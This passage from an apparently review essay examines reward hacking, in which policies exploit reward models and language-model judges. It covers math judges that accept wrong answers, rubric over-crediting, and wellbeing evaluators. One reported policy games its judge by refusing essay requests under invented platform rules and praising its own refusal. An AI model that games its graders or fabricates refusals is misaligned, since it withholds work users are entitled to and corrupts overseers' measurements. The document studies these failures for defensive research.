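In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) searched for exploits by training an attacker to write answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored poorly. They then added about 1,000 of these to the first model's training data as examples of bad answers. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and policies could train for about three times as many steps before exploiting the reward model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026)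 likewise found that policies drifted less when their reward models had been through adversarial training, and a language-model judge preferred those policies' answers. But an attacker that relies on disagreement between two reward models will miss any exploit that both score highly.

The study closest to human wellbeing had a less encouraging result. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model against a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. The counselling model's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, while the reward kept rising. The researchers then retrained the reward model on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 that targeted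 the exploits they had found. Its accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a new policy still exploited it, mostly in new ways.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with corrections during training. Every five steps, a large language model read a sample of replies and could write a penalty for a habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. A smaller model then applied the penalties to every reply. With the original reward model, the benchmark score now peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The model that wrote the penalties also graded the benchmark, which may have favored the method, but another grader confirmed that the score declined without penalties. The method can only respond to an exploit after it has appeared in several replies, which may be soon enough for a verbal habit but not for the demolition of a neighbourhood.

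### Mistakes in the gold model

Except in the mathematics test, true value in these experiments is the output of a learned model. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a small reward model picked answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" It picked a sponge from ten candidates and a pothole from 30,000. The gold model scored the sponge 0.48 and the pothole 0.55, so the pothole was the better answer by the study's definition.

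Larger gold models make mistakes too. The attacker built by Bukharin and colleagues fooled three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, more than 80% of the time. The researchers had used the 70-billion-parameter model as the gold model in another experiment. Some of the attacker's successful answers had no punctuation or contained random text.

The 32-billion-parameter gold model used by Raychev and colleagues agreed with Reddit users' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but nobody compared its ratings with human judgments of the trained policies' stories. In one run, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated stage opened with the same line. The gold model usually preferred policies trained by judges that answered directly over those trained by judges that reasoned first. Another large model, asked about two of these pairings, agreed with the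 gold model in only 42 of 80 comparisons, about what guessing would produce.

The proxies learn from the gold model's labels, so they can learn its mistakes. If both overrate the same answer, the experiment counts this as a real improvement, so the measured peak may come later than the true one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

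## Training against language-model judges of different strength

Many developers now train models against a *language-model judge*, which reads and grades each answer. On school math problems, researchers can check the judge against an answer key instead of a gold model, which also makes mistakes.

### Two accounts of why judges fail

Wang contrasts two explanations of how quickly and thoroughly a policy learns to fool its judge. The *gap account* is that this depends on how capable the judge is relative to the policy. The *judge account* is that it depends on how good the judge is, whichever policy it grades. If a town improves its planner and its evaluator equally by replacing both with more capable models, the new evaluator would be about as easy to fool as the old one under the gap account, but harder to fool under the judge account.

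Kenton and colleagues take the gap view, writing that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Engels and colleagues' games also fit this view, since oversight usually failed more often as the evader's lead over the overseer grew. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy started out slightly worse at mathematics than the judge but soon overtook it. The judge's decline in the runs without a critic therefore fits the gap view, but longer training could also explain it, because it gives the policy more chances to find the judge's mistakes.

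In their runs with a judge that couldn't reason, the policy fooled the judge sooner. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the restriction both made the judge worse and put it further behind the policy, so both accounts predict the result.

The story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues also leave it unclear whether the judge's ability or its lead over the policy matters, because a larger judge is both better and further ahead. The experiments paired policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with judges of 0.6 to 14 billion. The 4-billion-parameter policy that their gold model rated highest was trained with a 14-billion-parameter judge, so extra size still helped when the judge was already much larger than the policy. Among judges that answered without reasoning, each doubling in size went with a gain of about 136 Elo points, enough to win roughly 69% of comparisons, but that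 figure is based on only a handful of pairings.

To tell the accounts apart, researchers need pairings in which the better judge has the smaller lead over its policy.

### An experiment that crosses judges and policies

Wang built 12 such pairings from two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After learning from 2,000 worked solutions, the policies solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems, respectively. Wang then trained the policies by reinforcement learning in 42 runs, each against a fixed judge that read a problem and a solution and answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct, without reasoning first.

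In the table, a judge's initial skill is the chance that it scores a correct solution above a wrong one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The fooled share is 0% if the judge accepts no more wrong solutions than it did at the start, and 100% if it accepts every wrong solution.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's initial skill | Steps until 30% fooled | Fooled share, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
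|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 13 | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 98% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 17 | 82% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 19 | 83% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 49 | 37% | 33% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 17 | 85% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 23 | 67% | 30% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 18 | 98% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 17 | 97% | 43% |
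| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 23 | 65% | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 34 | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 45 | 41% | 61% |

Within each family, policies fooled the larger judge less, although for OLMo-2 the difference could be due to chance. Across families, a judge's size is a poor guide to how easily it is fooled. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at 37%, 67% and 85% against the same policy.

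Before training anything against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang chose two comparisons for which the accounts make different predictions. The first is between the 3B judge with the 0.5B policy and the 7B judge with the 1.5B policy. The 3B judge is 6.3 times as large as its policy and the 7B judge 4.9 times, so the gap account predicts that the 3B judge's policy will take at least as long to reach the 30% mark. Instead, it reached the mark 2.6 times as fast, and the 3B judge's fooled share ended 40 percentage points higher. The second comparison is between the 1.5B judge with the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge with the 1.5B policy. The 1.5B judge has the larger lead over its policy, but that policy reached the 30% mark 1.6 times as fast, and the judge's fooled share ended 32 points higher.

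Both comparisons count against the gap account, but 12 pairings are too few to establish the judge account. Across the 12, the final fooled share had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial skill and −0.30 with the gap. The 95% interval for the difference between these correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so chance could explain the difference. The real uncertainty is larger, because each pairing had between two and four training runs and the pairings share judges and policies. The two measures are also hard to separate. Wang calculates the gap by putting the judge's skill on a suitable scale and subtracting a fixed amount for each policy, so with only two policies the measures can differ very little.

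Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as their policies, but the gap account is most worrying when the judge is less capable than the policy. The only smaller judge was Qwen3 0.6B, which has 39% as many parameters as its policy. That policy fooled it about as quickly and thoroughly as it fooled a judge of its own size. But the smaller judge could solve almost as many problems as the policy (58.5% against 61%), so it was only slightly less capable. The judge of equal size had also reached 97%, which left almost no room for a weaker one to do worse.

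No judge made its policy detectably better at mathematics. The largest average gain in any pairing was less than four percentage points, and accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges. When Wang rewarded the 1.5B policy for matching the answer key instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges caused that policy's lack of progress. The 0.5B policy didn't detectably improve with the answer key either. The 7B judge therefore resisted exploitation well enough to prevent harm but too weakly to be useful.

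The wrong solutions that the judges accepted contained ordinary errors rather than strange tricks. In a sample of 220, the most common fault was a sensible-looking plan that didn't answer the question (127 cases), followed by arithmetic slips (54) and misread quantities (28). In most pairings, the wrong solutions that the judge accepted were shorter than the ones it rejected.

### Larger policies against the same grader

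Holding the judge fixed and enlarging the policy is a cleaner test of the gap account. Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The policies answered medical questions, and a grading model checked each answer against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for that question. The researchers used the judgments of a panel of three much stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as the ground truth.

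Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. For the 7B policy trained against GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. The 14B and 32B policies also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. If the capability gap between policy and grader mattered most, the 32B policy should have exploited the grader faster.

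With a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of gains that were wrongly credited stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. The contrast was similar on science questions, where the share rose from 63% to 75% under the weak grader and stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong one. On ordinary answers, the weak grader had agreed with the panel about 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong one had agreed about 92% of the time in both. A moderate difference in accuracy on ordinary answers thus accompanied a large difference when models were trained against the graders.

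Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical test, confirmed that training with the weak grader eventually made the policy worse. That policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its gain to the end.

The strong grader wrongly gave credit about one-seventh as many times as the weak one, but its errors were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. In about a third of the errors, the grader gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, such as stating a drug's dose but not its side effects when both were required. In others, it credited something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The researchers had the budget for only one training run per combination, and their panel also consists of language models. But the panel's verdicts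 matched those of medical and science experts about as well as human graders match one another.

Other evidence on policy size is less consistent. With Wang's 3B Qwen judge, the larger policy took somewhat longer to reach the 30% mark, but with the 7B judge, policy size made no clear difference. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, larger policies peaked earlier when the judge reasoned.

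### When a model grades its own answers

There is no gap in size when the same model serves as both judge and policy. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models to produce answers to school mathematics problems that they would approve themselves. Zhou also kept the policy from reasoning at length, which held the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy down to about 20%. After two rounds of training, the share of its own answers that this model approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

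In this experiment, larger judges were no harder to fool when the policies trained against them grew equally. After the first round, judges with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters accepted 89%, 93% and 89% of their own policy's wrong answers. The gap account predicts this result, which is the strongest evidence for it here.

Judges that played no part in the training also accepted more wrong answers after it. A 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 57% of the 4B policy's wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. Requiring three models from different families to agree helped only a little, since all three still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou trained a policy to satisfy all three, that figure reached 73%, and a fourth judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers.

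The judges could have caught these errors. The 4B model solved 93% of the problems when given time to work through them itself. But once it saw a proposed answer, it mostly judged whether the answer looked right. When told to recompute the answer and reject if unsure, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When Zhou required it to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. In training runs where the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and then checked for a match, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy didn't become more accurate, but its approval rate no longer rose without a gain in accuracy.

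This fix works only if the judge can solve the problem itself, however capable the policy is. On programming tasks, it helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse. The problem must also have a single right answer. An evaluator could draw up its own plan for a town before looking at the planner's, but the planner's could differ and still be good.

Zhou points out that a judge can exaggerate a policy's success only on wrong answers, so the exaggeration can reach 80 percentage points for a policy that is right 20% of the time but only 16 for one that is right 84% of the time. When Zhou let the 4B policy reason, its accuracy was about 84% and the exaggeration after training was only 9 points. Optimization against a judge is therefore most dangerous on tasks the policy mostly fails.

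Outcomes also vary by chance from run to run. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, approval rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs.

### Predicting which weakness a policy will exploit

A judge usually has many weaknesses, and a policy may never come across most of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. Their judges compared each answer with the correct one, yet some accepted a single "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. They listed 14 such patterns. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two rates to get what they call the pattern's *exposure*. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers per training step gives the number of rewards the pattern will earn per step at the start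 of training. For example, with 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step, while one that appears in 1% and gets past the judge 90% of the time earns about 2.3.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against seven judges in 36 main runs. In the 12 runs where the policy exploited the judge, it always began with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted this first pattern in only six of these runs, and the policy's habits alone predicted it in two. Higher exposure also led to earlier exploitation. In every case, the policy collected about 230 to 800 rewards for a pattern before that pattern took hold.

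These results complicate the judge account, because ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to which judges were safe. One judge, fine-tuned to check answers, correctly judged about 98% of the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93% for the model it was built from. But it accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems and the original in one. The smallest judge, a specialized checker with half a billion parameters, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. A general-purpose judge 14 times its size accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems.

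They also complicate the gap account. Exposure depends on what the policy tends to write and which errors the judge tends to miss, and neither follows directly from general ability. A more capable policy could exploit a judge more, because it produces convincing errors more often, or less, because it makes fewer errors.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm compares eight answers to each problem and reinforces those that earn more than the rest. It reinforces an exploit strongly on a hard problem, where the exploit may be the only answer that earns anything, and weakly on an easy one, where several honest answers also earn the reward. Similarly, a planner may be most likely to learn exploits in towns where it can't find a good plan.

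An important limit of the method is that Lyu and colleagues planted these patterns in the policy's earlier training data. They did so because the policy otherwise produced the patterns in only 19 of about 175,000 answers and exploited nothing within 300 steps. Longer training, or a policy that explores more widely, might turn up rare patterns without this help.

Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. In four runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule. The policy exploited another each time, and the researchers correctly predicted which one in three of the runs. These predictions require a list of weaknesses to check. An evaluator of town plans has no equivalent list, and its developers couldn't calculate the exposure of a kind of plan nobody had thought of.

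### Judges that reason before they grade

Reasoning before grading might help judges that fail because they settle for what looks right. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests that have no answer key. They treated scores from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, as the ground truth. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to imitate those scores, then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges.

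Every policy trained against a judge that scored answers directly ended up with nearly full marks from its judge and falling marks from the reference model. With larger judges, the reference model's scores peaked higher and declined later, but they still declined even with the 14B judge. Policies trained against 4B and 8B judges that reasoned before scoring did far better, and their scores from the reference model kept rising throughout training. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens before scoring also produced policies that the reference model scored higher than those trained against judges that wrote 200 or 43.

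The researchers then read the policies' outputs. In one example, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, replied that platform rules forbade it to write essays. It then added a marker suggesting that the answer had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request. The policy used the same strategy in all of the more than 100 examples the researchers checked. The reference model gave these replies high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the strategy.

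The trick also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test that GPT-4.1 grades, the policy beat the comparison model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The policy had 8B parameters and was trained against a 4B judge, but it had learned to mislead much larger models. The other two policies did much worse on this test.

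The reference model could therefore no longer distinguish good outputs from bad ones, so its higher scores don't show that reasoning judges trained better policies. If no human had read the outputs, the experiment would have counted as a success for reasoning judges.

One possible explanation is that the reasoning judges, which had learned to copy the reference model's written reasoning as well as its scores, also learned to miss the same flaws in answers. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without examples of that reasoning, the policies fooled the judges but not the reference model. Yet at 4 billion parameters, the two kinds of judge agreed with the reference model almost equally well on ordinary answers, scoring 85.1 and 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Training an evaluator to reason like a better one may make it easier for an optimizer to learn to fool the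 better one.

The same explanation might resolve a conflict between Liu and colleagues' findings and those of Raychev and colleagues, who found that judges that answered directly usually trained better policies than judges that reasoned. In each study, the judges that did better worked like the reference model, which reasoned in Liu and colleagues' study and answered directly in Raychev and colleagues'. Raychev and colleagues say their reference model may have shared preferences with the judges that answered directly, but they didn't test this.

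They found another sign that accuracy on a fixed test is the wrong thing to aim for. They saved copies of a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each to train a policy. According to the reference model, a copy that was right 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later copy that was right 82.3%.

Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways to make the judge's task easier. When they showed the judge two solutions to compare instead of one, the policy learned to fool the judge faster. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered peak accuracy and led to a rapid decline.

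### Criteria that nobody wrote down

A judge can also apply its instructions correctly and still reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues found this in the medical runs with the strong grader, when they asked the panel of three models to compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged the answers as a whole, without a rubric.

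After training, the policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a scale from 1 to 7, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Their overall rating fell by 1.02 points, and they were 2.8 times as long as before.

The rubrics' weighting may explain the decline. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a warning, and less than 9% to things it should avoid, such as false claims. A doctor can list the points a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of "should contain" criteria that the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of "should avoid" criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. The researchers didn't retrain with different weights, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

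With the stronger grader, the overall rating fell less than half as much as with the weak grader in medicine, and about a fifth as much in science. But judges without a rubric still preferred the model from before training in all four combinations of subject and grader. The stronger grader avoided many false credits but applied the same list of criteria. Neither the gap account nor the judge account explains this failure, because it would also occur with a perfect grader.

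The verdict against the trained policy is open to doubt. When grading without a rubric, the judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors, which probably counted against long answers. The same policy had improved on HealthBench, but HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three-quarters of their weight goes to things an answer should contain.

The town could make the same mistake with an evaluator that never miscounts. Suppose its rubric awards points for a clinic within ten minutes' walk, a park, a school place for every child and good housing. The plan with the towers would correctly get full marks under that rubric, and a larger evaluator would only produce the same score more reliably.

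Having a strong evaluator judge answers as a whole during training may not prevent the decline, even though the panel noticed it once it could judge them that way. The judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment had general instructions about helpfulness and accuracy instead of a detailed rubric, and the policy still learned to fool them with invented rules.

Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning signal that needs no stronger judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. This difference shrinks as long as training is teaching the policy what the rubric asks for. Under the weak grader, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, so developers could have used it to decide when to stop training. However, the signal compares the policy only with answers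 written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits. The researchers suggest adding more criteria about what to avoid, or updating the rubrics during training. Someone would still have to think of the missing criterion, and few people would think to rule out moving the whole town at once before seeing a plan that proposed it.

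## How existing evaluators of wellbeing have been tested

The medical rubrics scored what an answer contained, not how the patient fared afterwards. A few evaluators come closer to scoring wellbeing. Older ones predict how pleasant a situation would be, and newer ones predict how someone would feel during a conversation.

### Predicting how pleasant a situation is

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples for testing what language models know about common moral judgments. In its utilitarianism task, a model learns to score wellbeing. Paid workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for a typical person in the United States. Biting into a sour apple, for instance, is more pleasant than biting into a sour laundry detergent pod. Other workers then ranked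 the scenarios again, and the researchers removed those that caused substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000 pairs.

The model reads one scenario at a time and gives it a score U. If people found s₁ more pleasant than s₂, the model's error on that pair is

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂))

where σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability. The error shrinks as the more pleasant scenario's lead grows. Only differences between scores count.

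The researchers used an ordinary test set and a harder one, which they filtered to remove superficial cues that let a model answer correctly without understanding the scenario. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Ordinary test | Filtered test |
|---|---|---|
| Word averaging | 67.9% | 42.6% |
| BERT-base | 73.4% | 44.9% |
| BERT-large | 74.6% | 49.1% |
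| RoBERTa-large | 79.5% | 62.9% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.9% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3, given only a few examples | 73.7% | 64.8% |

BERT-large is a bigger version of BERT-base, and the extra size added 1.2 points on the ordinary test and 4.2 on the filtered one. RoBERTa-large has the same architecture as BERT-large but was trained on about ten times as much text, which added another 4.9 and 13.8 points. Size and data both helped more on the filtered test, which is harder, and data helped more than size. GPT-3 was by far the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, but it wasn't trained on the task, so its scores aren't directly comparable.

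This is mildly encouraging for the idea that better evaluators are more robust. But the filtered test is a fixed list of difficult examples, and nobody searched for each model's own mistakes. All these models are also very weak by current standards, so their scores don't indicate how well a language model would do today.

Hendrycks and colleagues found mistakes just by trying out sentences on RoBERTa-large. It scored winning $100,000 at 15.2, winning $101,000 at 14.9 and winning $101,101 at 11.5. A half-full cup got 0.2 and a half-empty one −1.7. "Everyone on Earth died" got a higher score than "I got into a severe car accident". An optimizer using these scores to choose between those two outcomes would have chosen human extinction, even though the evaluator ranked almost 80% of ordinary pairs correctly. The workers had mostly described everyday events in one person's life, which presumably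 taught the model little about outcomes on that scale.

In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) were concerned that recommendation systems maximize watch time, which can keep people watching things that make them unhappy. They had nine people compare each pair of silent video clips, each about 14 seconds long, and say which was more pleasant. They kept only the pairs on which at least eight agreed.

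The best model chose the more pleasant of two clips 86.7% of the time. Without earlier training on recognizing human actions, the same model scored only 63.4%, so general knowledge of what happens in videos helped a great deal. It put three or four clips in the right order only 44.6% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Accuracy on pairs therefore overstates how well an evaluator would rank a long list of options, which is what optimization requires.

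In a second dataset of about 61,000 clips, viewers chose from 27 emotions. A simple formula based on how strongly viewers felt each one was 89.6% accurate at predicting which clip they would find more pleasant. Using joy alone, it was 51% accurate, no better than chance. So even for a 14-second clip, a single positive emotion is a poor proxy for how pleasant the experience is. These tests all measured accuracy on new clips, so they don't show what kind of video would score highest if a system could generate its own.

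### Using a wellbeing evaluator as a conscience

The AI Safety Book suggests a more cautious use for such evaluators, as an "artificial conscience" for a system that has another goal. The system estimates the reward from each possible action, then subtracts a penalty if the wellbeing evaluator scores the action below a threshold. The book cites a real incident in which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested that a ten-year-old girl touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. A wellbeing evaluator that scored this at −6 could have blocked the suggestion.

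Under this arrangement, the system gains nothing by raising an action's wellbeing score far above the threshold, so it has less reason to look for plans that the evaluator greatly overrates. It still has some reason to look for mistakes, because it benefits whenever the evaluator scores a harmful but highly rewarded action just high enough to pass.

Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Training fixes only the differences between the ETHICS models' scores, so designers would have to use examples to decide where "bad" begins. With RoBERTa-large, a threshold just above the score for the car accident could have blocked the accident but allowed the death of everyone on Earth.

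### Training on a simulated user's feelings

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a policy directly on a predicted emotional state. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, played a person looking for support, with a personality, a backstory and a hidden wish about how the conversation should go. After each reply from the policy, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about how the reply would make the person feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The policy's reward was the score at the end of the conversation.

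The policy was a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, trained on 500 scenarios. On 100 new scenarios, its average emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 scored by Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's mathematics score fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6.

However, DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the test, so 79.2 is a proxy score. The policy's score in everyday chat, which wasn't part of the training, rose from 37.8 to 62.1, but this score also came from a simulated user. A language-model judge rated the trained policy higher on five skills, including understanding the user's emotions and offering practical suggestions. The paper also reports that the policy didn't raise its score simply by writing longer replies, which rules out one common exploit but not others,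 such as flattery.

The value of these results depends on whether the simulated user's feelings resemble a real person's. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced the simulator and tested it in several ways. The simulator's emotion scores had a correlation of 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire psychologists use to assess relationships in counselling. But DeepSeek-V3, rather than a client or counsellor, filled in the questionnaire after reading the simulated user's "inner thoughts". DeepSeek-V3 had usually generated those thoughts too, so the correlation mostly shows that the model is consistent with itself.

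A small test with people is better evidence. Four annotators read 100 conversations and judged whether the user's mood should go up or down. The simulator agreed with the majority 90% of the time and with individual annotators 85.3%, while the annotators agreed with one another 78.5%. Zhang and colleagues also had four language models play the user, and the resulting rankings of ten chatbots were similar, with rank correlations of at least 0.84.

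These are good results for average-case accuracy. But the annotators were guessing how a fictional person's feelings changed, and they judged only the direction of the change. None of the ten chatbots had been trained to raise the simulator's score, so the agreement might not hold for chatbots that were. A simple check would be to use one of the other three simulators to test a policy trained to raise this one's score.

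Even a perfectly accurate simulator could reward the wrong thing. In 66 of *RLVER*'s 500 training scenarios, the user's hidden wish was to hear that they weren't at fault. Saying so would presumably raise the emotion score whether or not it was true or helped the person, much as Hibbard's machine could have earned its reward by producing smiles. In other scenarios, though, users want help reflecting on their own behavior or a critical analysis of what went wrong. In every scenario, scoring stops when the conversation ends, so the score can't reflect whether the person later repaired the friendship or repeated the mistake.

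### A stricter simulated user

*RLVER* also compared two versions of the simulated user. The strict version said less about its needs and responded positively to 33.1% of the policy's attempts at support, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary version. The researchers trained policies against each version, with and without a reasoning step before each reply, then tested every policy on both versions.

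| Simulated user in training | Policy reasons first | Score from ordinary user | Score from strict user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Ordinary | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Strict | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Strict | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Training with the strict user gave worse results in every case, even when the strict user did the testing. The researchers suggest that a user who rarely responds well gives a weak policy too little feedback to learn from. Being harder to please doesn't make an evaluator more useful for training or a better judge of wellbeing. Both versions relied on DeepSeek-V3, so the comparison doesn't show what a more capable simulator would do.

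### An accurate judge that the policy exploited

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot and compared two kinds of empathy evaluator. The first, WorldPM, is a 72-billion-parameter reward model that gives each reply a numerical score. The second is a language-model judge that reasons about what the particular user needs, then decides whether the reply is better than a reference reply. Both learned from the same preference data.

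WorldPM was more accurate than the judge. It chose the better reply in 98% of test comparisons similar to its training data, and in 78% of comparisons where a different chatbot had written the replies. The judge, with 32 billion parameters, scored 93% and 69%, though to be marked correct it had to choose the better reply in both orders. A version of the judge with 8 billion parameters scored 83% and 54%, so the larger judge was more accurate on these tests.

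Training a policy against each of the two evaluators reversed their ranking. With WorldPM, the policy's replies grew to the maximum length within a few training steps, and the reward rose with them. The preferred replies in WorldPM's training data were usually longer, and it had learned to favor length regardless of content. With the judge, the reward grew steadily and the policy's behavior didn't become extreme.

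The larger, more accurate evaluator was therefore easier to exploit, but probably not because of its size. The two evaluators worked differently, and the judge was paired with a second evaluator that rewarded human-sounding replies. Comparing replies with a reference, as the judge did, also helped. When WorldPM was used this way, the policy began to exploit it after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. The judge's reward grew steadily, but this doesn't prove that the judge was robust, since a policy can also exploit an evaluator gradually.

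An evaluator that is better at recognizing old exploits can still be the wrong one to train against. Echo-N1 tested two evaluators of whether replies sound human, using strange replies that had fooled earlier evaluators. The one that saw only the reply got 90.6% right, while the one that also saw the conversation got 31.3%. They were about equally accurate on ordinary examples. In training, however, the policy badly exploited the first evaluator by writing natural-sounding replies that made no sense in context, and only the second evaluator was usable.

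The finished chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations with people in distress, while the model it was built from succeeded in none. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the main measures of success, but it had also written the replies used to train the empathy evaluators. The chatbot may therefore have learned to express empathy the way Gemini does, which would have raised its scores.

A more capable judge that plays no part in training may detect exploits that the training judge misses. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge learned to write overlong replies, repeat recent lines and offer several possible replies in parentheses. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the policies learned new ones. All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers hadn't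 used in training because of its price and usage limits. The judge was grading how realistic the dialogue was, not wellbeing, and the result doesn't show how well Claude would have resisted policies trained against it. One reason for caution is that Liu and colleagues' policy fooled models much larger than its own judge.

None of these experiments varied both the size of a wellbeing evaluator and the strength of the optimizer training against it. *RLVER* varied the training algorithm, whether the policy reasoned and how strict the simulated user was, but not the size of either model. *Echo-N1* measured the accuracy of judges of two sizes, but in training it compared different kinds of evaluator, with one size of policy. A direct test would pair several sizes of evaluator with several sizes of policy, as Wang did for mathematics, and have people judge the results.

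### Wellbeing compared with Go, spam and mathematics

Before developers can retrain an evaluator on an exploit, someone has to establish that the exploit is bad. This is easy in the areas where most of the evidence on robustness comes from, but much harder for wellbeing.

| | Go | Spam | School mathematics | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a correct answer? | Yes, from the rules | Usually | Yes, from the answer key | In clear cases, but with no key to consult |
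| What does a label cost? | Computing time for a game | A few seconds of reading | Almost nothing once the key exists | Anything from a few ratings to a study lasting years |
| How soon do consequences show? | Within minutes | On reading the message | At once | Within seconds for a video, years for a town plan |
| Do people agree on the definition? | Yes | Mostly | Yes | On extremes, but often not on trade-offs |

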